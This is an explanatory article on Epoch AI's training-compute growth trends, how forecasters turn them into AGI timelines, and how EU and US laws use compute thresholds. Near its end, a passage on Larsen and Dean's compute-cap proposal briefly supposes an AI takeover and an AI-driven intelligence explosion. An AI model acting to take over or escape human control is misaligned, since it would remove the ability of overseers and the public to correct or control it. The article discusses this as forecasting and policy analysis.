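# How Epoch AI's compute trends are used in AI timeline forecasts and compute governance

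## The growth figures and their projection to 2030

Epoch AI is an independent non-profit research institute, founded in 2021, that measures how quickly the inputs to AI are growing. Its best-known figures concern training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It has found that the training compute of leading models grows about four- to fivefold a year. Forecasters use that rate to help estimate when very capable AI might arrive, and analysts use it to assess laws that apply to models whose training compute exceeds a fixed amount, known as a compute threshold.

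The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. FLOP/s, operations per second, measures the speed of a chip. Researchers write large totals in short form, so 2e25 means 2 followed by 25 zeros. A factor of ten is an order of magnitude, or OOM. Epoch adds notable models to its database on the basis of their citations, performance, use, cost or historical importance. Since 2024, it has defined frontier models as those that were among the ten largest by training compute when released. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a given level of performance requires, and it rises as methods improve. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year.

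Many developers keep their training compute secret, so Epoch has to estimate it. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released openly in 2024, is one of the easier cases. Meta trained it for 72 days on 16,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that analysts commonly use as a unit of computing capacity ("H100-equivalents"). Each H100 can perform about 1e15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so the whole cluster would have performed 1e26 FLOP at full speed. Epoch's estimate, based on the model's size and the amount of its training data, is 3.8e25 FLOP, a little under 40% of that maximum. Chips in real training runs spend much of their time waiting, so the two figures are roughly consistent. When a developer reveals neither hardware nor data, Epoch infers compute from the model's scores on standard tests. For models whose compute Epoch already knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on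 average.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Some sources give a yearly growth factor and others a doubling time. If compute multiplies by g each year, it doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln g months and gains log₁₀ g orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. At 4x a year, compute doubles every 6 months and gains 0.60 OOM a year. At 5x, it doubles every 5.2 months and gains 0.70 OOM. The difference compounds, so over six years 4x growth multiplies compute by about 4,100 and 5x growth by about 15,600.

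### What the data show up to 2024

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) fitted exponential trends to the training compute of 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Before 2010, compute doubled about every 21 months, close to the rate of Moore's law, which holds that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. From 2010, as deep learning grew rapidly, the doubling time fell to about 6 months.

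Sevilla and colleagues also saw a separate group of very large models, starting with the Go-playing program AlphaGo in late 2015, that used around a hundred times more compute than other models of the time. Compute in this group doubled only every 9.9 months (2.3x a year), with an uncertainty range of 7.7 to 17.1 months. The estimate rested on 16 models, which they had picked by intuition and justified afterwards with a statistical cut-off. They warned that the slower pace might be noise.

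Earlier estimates justify that caution, because one outlier at the end of a short series can make growth look either rapid or stalled. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, using 15 systems, found that compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, which is more than 11x a year. Alex Lyzhov then added seven later models and concluded that growth had stalled, since GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero from 2017.

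In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many compute estimates. The training compute of notable models had grown 4.1x a year between 2010 and May 2024 (90% confidence interval 3.7x to 4.6x), so the 2022 finding held up. For frontier models, Epoch replaced the old large-scale group with the top-ten rule, which is less sensitive to outliers. This gave a faster trend of 5.3x a year over the same period.

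Frontier growth was uneven, however. Epoch found strong evidence of a slowdown around 2018, after which the rate was 4.2x a year (3.6x to 4.9x). This estimate excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which spent most of their compute on simulating games. Including them lowers the rate to 3.3x, because two very high points just before the break make the fitted trend steeper before it and flatter after it. The estimate also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. If the line can jump at the break as well as change slope, the recent rate is 4.8x without the AlphaGo models and 4.4x with them.

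| Models measured | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale models (2022 paper) | Sept 2015–2022 | 2.3x | 9.9 months |
| Notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1x | 5.9 months |
| Frontier models | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3x | 5.0 months |
| Frontier models, without AlphaGo outliers | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2x | 5.8 months |
| Frontier models, with AlphaGo outliers | 2018–May 2024 | 3.3x | 7.0 months |
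| Ten largest language models | mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.0x | 5.2 months |

Epoch offers a tentative explanation for the slowdown. Until about 2018, researchers had far more computing power available than they were using and could scale up training quickly on small clusters. Training runs beyond roughly 1e22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to arrive.

Epoch's recommended summary figure, compute growth of 4–5x a year, fits the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in May 2020, with about 3e23 FLOP. At 4–5x a year, the largest model in March 2023, when GPT-4 appeared, would have used between 1e25 and 3e25 FLOP, and Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2e25. But the 4–5x rate was fitted partly to the models it is meant to predict. An analyst in mid-2020 would have measured growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier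 models, and would have projected anything from 8e24 to 7e25 FLOP for March 2023, a ninefold range.

Epoch AI also breaks the growth since 2018 into three factors: the number of chips in a run grew 1.69x a year, the length of runs 1.53x and the speed of each chip 1.41x. Multiplied together, these give 3.6x, below the 4.2x that Epoch measures directly, because some models lack data on one or more factors. Longer runs account for about a third of the total on a logarithmic scale. This makes the trend harder to extrapolate, because developers can keep adding chips for years but can hardly let a single run last that long.

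### The limits that Epoch examined for 2030

Continued growth at this pace would require far more electricity, chips and data than any developer had in 2024. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four possible constraints would allow in 2030. It assumed that a run would last two to nine months and that a single company could obtain 10% to 40% of the relevant supply of chips or distributed power.

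| Constraint | Projected supply | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1–5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across a US network of sites | 2–45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips available for training | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | (set by delays, not supply) | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Tokens are the word fragments, or equivalent pieces of images and sound, that a model processes. The range for data is wide because of doubts about quality and about how much video and audio can add to text. Latency limits training because signals must pass forwards and backwards through the whole model at each step, and adding chips cannot remove this delay entirely. Developers can process more data at each step, but past a certain batch size the extra data improves the model little. Larger models then need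 more steps in sequence, and the accumulated delays limit what a run can achieve in a given time.

Epoch concluded that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, about the same as the increase from GPT-2, a rudimentary text generator from 2019, to GPT-4. Epoch expected power to be the first constraint, followed by chip manufacturing.

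The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 chips. Each drew up to 1,700 watts, including cooling and supporting equipment, for a total of 27 MW. A run of 2e29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch expected three changes by 2030 to reduce the power needed: chips four times as energy-efficient, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic that would double efficiency again, and runs three times as long, which would spread the same work over more days. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 GW. The largest power station in the United States, the Grand Coulee dam, has a capacity of 6.8 GW.

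The power estimate depends heavily on the assumption that training runs will triple in length, from 72 days to about seven months. If runs stay at 72 days, the efficiency gain is 8-fold and the power requirement rises to 17 GW, which no single campus in Epoch's projections could supply, though a distributed network might. In a later study with EPRI, an electric power research organisation, Epoch AI revised this assumption, expecting run length to grow by only 10–20% a year because developers want to start afresh with better methods. It forecast that the largest runs of 2030 would draw 4–16 GW.

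These are all estimates of technical feasibility. Whether any company will build on this scale depends on its willingness to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, a decision Epoch did not analyze thoroughly in the 2024 report. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch report commissioned by Google DeepMind, returns to the question. It projects training runs of 1e29 FLOP by 2030 on current trends, using clusters that cost about $200 billion, and names investment as the largest uncertainty. As evidence that spending will continue, it notes that AI companies' revenues had been growing two- to threefold a year and that developers' plans were consistent with further scaling until at least 2028. The projection therefore depends on larger models continuing to improve enough, and earn enough, for investors to pay for the next ones.

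### The record since GPT-4

If training compute grew 4x a year from GPT-4's 2e25 FLOP in March 2023, it would reach 5e26 FLOP in July 2025. This matches Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released that month.

This close match deserves limited weight because the Grok 4 estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI derived its figures largely from xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague. The implied growth rate since GPT-4 would be 3x if the true number were half the estimate, and 5.3x if it were double. The known record has also barely moved since early 2025. xAI's previous model, Grok-3, appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI lists it as the first model above 1e26 FLOP. It used an estimated 4.6e26 FLOP, almost as much as Grok 4.

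Continuing at 4x a year gives about 2.6e27 FLOP by September 2026. A summary on Epoch AI's website at that time still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at a fifth of the trend value. The summary may be out of date, because it gives the largest data centre as 700,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, gives 1.5 million for Colossus 2 in Memphis. The dashboard still shows training compute for frontier language models, here meaning the top five, growing 5x a year since 2020. That figure does not establish whether the trend has continued, because it excludes models with no compute estimate.

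Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges in a footnote that the institute has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found no reliable estimates for recent models, so outsiders have had to guess. The article quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Anthropic trained its Claude Mythos model with around 1e27 FLOP, a figure inferred from the company's overall supply of compute. The 4x trend reached that level around January 2026, so the guess would put Mythos roughly on trend.

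Developers had the hardware for larger runs. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one site could perform over 20 GPT-4-scale runs every month by December 2025. Three months at that rate comes to more than 1.2e27 FLOP. At the 40% utilisation that Meta achieved with Llama, Colossus 2 would need about 50 days for the 2.6e27 FLOP run that the trend implies for September 2026.

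Still, there is direct evidence that some companies chose smaller runs. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI judges that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Developers first train a model on a large body of text, then refine it in a stage called post-training. New techniques for teaching models to reason made post-training so productive that developers could cut the compute for initial training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. OpenAI was under pressure to release quickly and had neither the time nor the data to apply the techniques at full scale. A larger run would also have tied up more chips. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that it "would be pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to commit about half of its chips to one run for three months when it also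 needed them for experiments and for serving users.

GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its compute, while the largest training run grew about 25-fold. The best models were mostly no longer the largest, so the trend in the largest models is a weaker guide to the best ones than it was in 2023. Epoch AI expected this gap to be temporary because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large share of total compute, after which further gains would again require more compute overall. It also noted that when a developer uses a large model to generate training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute that went into the large one.

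The flat record in 2026 is probably due more to non-disclosure than to a halt in the growth of the largest runs. Capacity kept growing, with OpenAI's total compute rising about fourfold a year through 2025, and Epoch expected the reason for keeping GPT-5 small to fade. But nobody outside the companies can confirm that a run as large as the trend predicts has taken place.

The case for a slowdown is stronger for the years ahead, partly because training runs may stop getting longer. Epoch AI cites reports that frontier training runs have settled at around two months. If they stay at that length, the remaining drivers, more chips and faster chips, would give growth of only 2.4x a year at their historical rates.

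Chip supply suggests a similar figure. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Training runs can outpace the chip supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. In 2025 a single frontier run occupied about 2.5% of installed capacity, and if runs grow 4x a year while capacity grows 2.5x, that share reaches 10% in about three years. Whole companies have less room to increase their share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, as in Epoch AI's illustration, they would hold about 80% within five years. Their growth would then have to slow to the industry's rate, unless spending on AI infrastructure, already close to $1 trillion a year, more than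 doubled annually.

The projection depends heavily on how soon these limits bind. Starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, growth of 4x a year leads to 2.6e29 FLOP by January 2030, slightly more than the run Epoch judged feasible. Growth of 2.5x a year leads to about 3e28 FLOP, less than a sixth of that feasible run.

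## From compute growth to dates for advanced AI

How far an eightfold difference in the largest training run of 2030 would shift the arrival of advanced AI is a separate question, and compute data cannot answer it alone. A compute-based forecast has four steps:

1. Project the training compute of leading models.
2. Add the expected gains in algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute.
3. Estimate what a model with that much effective compute could do.
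4. Choose a level of capability as the goal and find the year in which models reach it.

Forecasters use Epoch's estimate of 4–5x annual growth to project training compute. Epoch's researchers have also estimated how quickly algorithms improve, though with wider error margins. Forecasters rely on other evidence, and to a large extent on judgement, to link effective compute to capability and to choose which milestone to forecast.

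Suppose that each year developers use 4x as much compute, and better methods let them reach the same performance with a third of the compute. Effective compute then grows 12x a year. In orders of magnitude (OOM), the two rates add, so 0.60 plus 0.48 gives 1.08 OOM a year. Forecasters like this scale because they can use it to measure the gains from both bigger computers and better algorithms.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027

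*Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is a widely read forecast of this kind. Its opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". Aschenbrenner uses "AGI" to mean a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

He begins with Epoch's compute estimates for three OpenAI models: 4e21 FLOP for GPT-2 in 2019, 3e23 for GPT-3 in 2020, and between 8e24 and 4e25 for GPT-4 in 2023. From these he concludes that GPT-4 used roughly 3,000 to 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOM) more. He adds 1 to 2 OOM for better algorithms, for a total increase in effective compute of 4.5 to 6 OOM. He then asks when the next increase of that size will arrive.

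His effective-compute projection draws on Epoch's research for both compute and algorithms. Citing Epoch's data, he assumes that compute grows by 0.5 OOM (3.2x) a year. This is below the 4–5x that Epoch recommends, so his forecast does not rely on an inflated compute trend. He also assumes 0.5 OOM a year for algorithms, based on Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's 2022 study of ImageNet, an image-recognition test, and later work by Epoch on language models.

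Aschenbrenner's best guess is a further 5 OOM by the end of 2027, within a range of 3 to 6. His two growth rates add up to 1 OOM a year, which gives only 4 OOM in the four years he describes. They reach 5 if the count starts in August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training. Compute also grew unusually fast from GPT-2 to GPT-4, at nearly 1 OOM a year, which Aschenbrenner attributes partly to a one-time move from a small experiment to a whole data centre.

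He treats "unhobbling" as a separate source of progress, meaning changes that let a model make better use of abilities it already has, for example by reasoning step by step, using software tools or working through a long task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the basic version of GPT-4 completed 5% of a set of practical tasks. OpenAI's post-training at release raised this to 20%, and later improvements and tools raised it to nearly 40%. Epoch surveyed such techniques and found that they were typically worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective compute on many tests.

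Aschenbrenner expected the largest gains to come from letting models think for longer. A model that could use millions of tokens on a problem, instead of hundreds, would be doing the equivalent of months of human work instead of minutes. In a study of the board game Hex, 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) of extra compute during play could replace about 1 OOM of training compute. If the same ratio held for language models, 4 OOM more thinking would be worth about 3 OOM of training. Developers later trained models to reason at length, as he had expected, but the ratio came from a board game, and he suggested only that it might apply to language models.

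Aschenbrenner translates effective compute into capability by analogy with schooling. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and infers that another increase in effective compute of the same size would probably take models past PhDs and leading experts. He calls the comparison "highly imperfect". It is the weakest part of the forecast because it extrapolates from a single earlier jump on a scale that has no units. Readers could accept all of his compute figures and still disagree about what another five orders of magnitude would achieve. He also acknowledges that progress could stall if developers run out of data, and that models could remain expert chatbots rather than become independent workers.

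His hardware forecasts are easier to check. In a later chapter, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he projects that the largest training cluster will grow tenfold every two years. The table compares this projection with the largest single sites in Epoch's data, which comes from satellite images, permits and company statements.

| Year | Aschenbrenner's largest cluster | Largest site by computing capacity |
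|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 H100-equivalents, 0.1 GW | 100,000 H100-equivalents (Colossus 1) |
| 2026 | 1 million, 1 GW | 1.5 million, 1.2 GW (Colossus 2) |
| 2028 | 10 million, 10 GW | 3.7 million, 1.6 GW (Meta Hyperion, planned) |

His forecast for 2026 was accurate, if slightly low. Epoch AI's power figure for Colossus 2 does not include cooling. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is 3.3x a year, almost exactly his 0.5 OOM. But the comparison only tests how much hardware companies would build in one place. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* notes that companies do not necessarily use a whole data centre for a single training run.

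The forecast for 2028 looks too high. Meta Hyperion would have little more than a third of the predicted computing capacity, and the largest planned site by power, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, would reach 2.3 GW. Epoch counts planned sites only once construction has started, so more may be added, and companies could link several sites for one training run. In either case, companies would have to build much faster than their current projects imply.

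Aschenbrenner projects that a cluster in 2030 will draw 100 GW and cost over $1 trillion. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolates from past systems to 9 GW and $200 billion for June 2030. Much of the difference in power comes from Aschenbrenner's assumption that each H100-equivalent will continue to need 1 kilowatt. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that computing performance per watt had improved 1.34x a year. At that rate it would improve about tenfold from 2022 to 2030, and the same computing capacity would need about 10 GW. Aschenbrenner's date for AGI does not depend on the $1 trillion cluster, since he thought one costing $100 billion or less would probably be enough.

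### Why forecasters who share the compute data disagree

Ege Erdil, whose work supplied one of Aschenbrenner's growth rates, has held far longer timelines than Aschenbrenner. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he expected it to take about another 30 years to automate everything a remote worker can do. In a conversation published by Epoch AI, Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then his colleague at Epoch AI, said their timelines differed by roughly a factor of three.

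Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, has since brought his dates forward. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. His opponent in that debate, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to automate AI research fully in 2027, and that superintelligence would probably follow soon after. The dates differ partly because the two men are forecasting different milestones, and AI could automate its own development well before it could do every other job.

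The larger disagreement is over what Erdil calls a software-only singularity, in which the supply of chips stays fixed but AI systems find better algorithms, which make them better at AI research and lead to further improvements. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance of happening within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. A more accurate estimate of training compute growth would do little to settle the disagreement, because the scenario does not require compute to grow.

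Aschenbrenner's case for such a feedback loop starts from the pace of past research. Algorithmic efficiency growing at half an order of magnitude a year improves 100-fold in four years. He estimates that the research effort at a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold over a similar period. If ten times the effort produces a hundred times the efficiency, he argues, AI systems that take over the research should be able to keep progress accelerating. He also cites growth models by Tom Davidson and Carl Shulman, and research by Epoch, as support.

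This calculation includes researchers but not the compute they used for experiments. If experiment compute grew as fast as Aschenbrenner's trend for training compute, it also increased 100-fold in those four years and could explain much of the progress. Elsewhere, he calls limited experiment compute probably the most important bottleneck. He reports an objection from his friend James Bradbury, who argued that the tens of thousands of academic researchers in machine learning contribute so little to progress at the leading labs because they lack compute.

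Aschenbrenner replies that few academics worked on language models until recently, and that those who did lacked the labs' private knowledge. He also expects automated researchers to get at least ten times as much out of each unit of compute, by testing ideas at small scale and avoiding failed experiments. Colleagues at AI labs agreed that avoiding bugs and unnecessary runs could save a factor of 3 to 10 on most projects. Their estimate supports part of his tenfold figure, but it is an informal judgement about human research, not a measurement of automated research. In his slower scenario, AI speeds up research by 1.5–2x in 2026 or 2027, and more than tenfold by 2028 or 2029.

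### Whether capability still follows compute

Another objection is that training compute is no longer a useful guide to capability, since most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used far less of it than the largest training run. The best reply is to count all the compute used in research, including experiments that lead to better training methods. Those experiments can let a company train a smaller model that performs better, so the improvement still depends on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) bases a model on this idea. It measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent can complete with a given success rate, usually 50%. This horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

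The model has two parts. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute, so Y = F(A × C), where C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency in turn grows in proportion to experiment compute E, at a ratio λ/β. Here λ measures how strongly extra experiments speed up progress, and β how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. If training and experiment compute both keep a constant share of total research compute, then:

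growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

The term γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. If γ is constant, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share nearly the same training methods, so their differences mostly reflect compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon that remained after allowing for differences between families and tests. The relationship flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta had made them bigger without giving them more data. Adjusting for this raised the share to 95%. The fit also implied that algorithms improve about 3.5x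 a year, close to Aschenbrenner's 0.5 OOM (about 3.2x).

This is reasonable evidence that extra training compute lengthens the tasks an AI model can complete when methods stay fixed. However, it covers only two model families and 30 data points, and the team inferred most of the time horizons from other tests. It also does not test the second part of the forecasting model, because comparing AI models that use the same algorithms cannot show what produces better algorithms. The historical data do not establish this either. Research compute and time horizons both rose steadily at OpenAI, but any other input that grew steadily over those years would also correlate with time horizons.

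Spending figures from 2026 are consistent with the reply but don't prove it. Epoch AI reported in November that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These companies therefore made progress while their compute was growing rapidly, even though the largest publicly known training run had barely changed in size since early 2025. It is unclear from the totals how much of the spending went to research.

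### What a slowdown would do to the dates

Whitfill and colleagues used their model to estimate the effect of slower compute growth. They reconstructed OpenAI's research compute since 2018 from its tax filings and Epoch's data. For the years to 2030, they used the company's spending projections, as reported in the press, in which growth stays near its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. They assumed that after 2030 growth would continue at its 2029–2030 rate, and that the amount of computing a dollar buys would keep increasing as it had since 2018.

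If the old trend continued, AI agents would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2029. With slower compute growth, they would reach this level in 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay for month-long tasks would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because less of the progress towards them happens before compute growth slows.

These delays depend on leaving out the feedback loop that Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about. Whitfill and colleagues treat experiment compute as the only input to better algorithms, which rules out a software-only singularity by assumption. In an appendix, they add human researchers as a second input, and the results stay the same if growth in the number of researchers slows along with growth in compute. The results would no longer hold if AI systems could supply rapidly growing research labour.

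Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes a much longer slowdown. Nesov uses his own estimates of the hardware in successive training systems. GPT-4's 2022 system could perform 7.2e18 operations a second. He expected OpenAI's planned site in Abilene, Texas, to reach about 1.1e21 in 2026, roughly 160 times as many, which implies growth of 3.55x a year. His forecast, equal to 1.1 million H100-equivalents, was close to Epoch AI's figure of 1.02 million for the site.

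Most of that growth comes from rising budgets. Nesov calculates that a training system that kept to the trend would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, and considers the second figure implausible unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Once budgets stop rising, compute can grow only as fast as chips become cheaper. Epoch estimates that computing power per dollar grows 1.39x a year, and Nesov's comparison of recent systems gives 1.42x. Training systems would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but at 1.4x a year the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a slowdown from 3.55x to 1.4x would lengthen the doubling time of time horizons from seven months to a little over two years.

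A shortage of training data would add to the problem. Many recent models activate only a small part of the network for each token, which saves compute but requires more training text. Nesov estimates that a very sparse model using the full 2028 system would need about 1,400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets disclosed by early 2025 held around 40 trillion, and repeating text many times brings diminishing returns. He concludes that a delay of decades would also require that training models to reason adds few general abilities, which he regarded as an open question.

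Informal estimates in replies to the essay suggest a milder and later slowdown. One commenter starts from the supply of chips instead of budgets. If production keeps growing 1.3x a year and chip performance 1.2x, compute would grow 1.56x a year, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of 22. Another commenter expects progress to lag behind compute, because companies need time to make full use of the hardware they already have. If compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, the effect on AI progress would become obvious only around 2031 or 2032.

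A slowdown could also be deliberate. In November 2026, Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* proposed that AI companies limit the share of their compute that goes to making models more capable. Companies would log every job on their chips, classify it by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. In an example disclosure, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. Under the proposal, it would move much of the research compute to serving customers and to safety work.

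Larsen and Dean, who published the proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog, roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration driven by AI doing AI research, by one year. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% reduces compute for capabilities by a factor of 4.3. A company whose total compute grows 4x a year would regain its original level of capabilities compute after about a year, and one growing 3x a year would do so after 16 months. The cap lowers research compute once but doesn't change its growth rate, so the delay does not keep lengthening as it does in the forecasts of Nesov and of Whitfill and colleagues.

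The estimate also assumes that companies could not disguise capabilities research. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety, and concede that many cases are hard to classify. They are not very confident in any single detail of the plan, and expect a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to put longer-lasting restrictions in place.

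## Why laws use training compute and how the numbers were chosen

Before training a model, a developer knows roughly how many operations the run will take but cannot yet test the model. Legislators in the EU and the US have therefore used training compute to pick out the models that need closer attention. If a model crosses a compute threshold, its developer has to report to a government, test the model or take precautions, but the crossing does not make the model illegal.

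### The European thresholds

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and stricter rules for those that pose "systemic risk". A model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. The consolidated text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, keeps that figure.

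A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts, so they can give notice before the model is trained. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

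Developers can contest the classification by arguing that their model is not among the most advanced, but they have to supply the evidence, and their duties continue while the Commission decides. Pointing to safeguards does not help their case because, in the Commission's view, a model that needs safeguards to be safe still poses the risk.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

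The guidelines also set a lower figure, 1e23 FLOP, to help developers judge whether a model is general-purpose. A model probably qualifies if it took more than that to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source releases. The figure is only an indicator, so a model trained with 1e24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and a model trained with less than 1e23 FLOP would be if it proved widely capable.

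Developers also need to know which operations to count. The AI Act uses cumulative compute, which includes the initial training run, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. When a large model produces training data for a small one, the small model's total excludes the compute used to train the large model but includes the compute used to generate the data, unless the data are public. Failed experiments and safety tests do not count. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, which is equivalent to a little over two months of growth in training compute at 4x a year.

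### The American thresholds

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 1e26 operations (Section 4.2, Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 1e23. Companies had to disclose their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. They did not need permission to train.

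Companies also had to report any computing cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical capacity of 1e20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 1e26 operations in 1 million seconds, or about 11.6 days. At the 40% utilisation Meta achieved with Llama, it would need 29 days. At 16-bit precision, this capacity takes about 100,000 H100s, as many as Colossus 1 had in 2024. The rule would therefore have shown the government which companies could cross the model threshold within a month. The order also required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which US cloud companies would report large training runs by foreign customers.

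President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the 1e26 figure. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 1e26 operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same compute figure and was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

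### Where the numbers came from

Neither Article 51 nor section 4.2 explains its number. The executive order's 1e26 threshold was to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions. No known model had reached that level in 2023, so the order covered only future models.

There is a little more evidence about how the EU chose its figure. EU negotiators settled on 1e25 in December 2023, and the Commission then told journalists that it had chosen the figure to capture the frontier models of the time, according to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. The Commission also maintained that lawmakers had not discussed whether the threshold would apply to specific models such as GPT-4 or Gemini. But choosing a threshold to capture frontier models seems to require some idea of how much compute they had used. In *Training Compute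 Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) also think the figure was probably meant to match the most advanced models when the law was drafted.

In a statement the day after the negotiations ended, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker objected that the threshold was too high. He wrote that, to his knowledge, only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it (Hacker, 2023).

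Epoch published its growth rate of 4–5x a year in 2024, too late for either number to be based on it. Both sets of drafters could have used the 2022 paper by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, which estimated a doubling time of about six months, but neither provision refers to it. A growth rate alone would not have been enough, because a regulator needs estimates for individual models to set a threshold at the frontier. The growth rate only helps the regulator judge how long the threshold will stay there.

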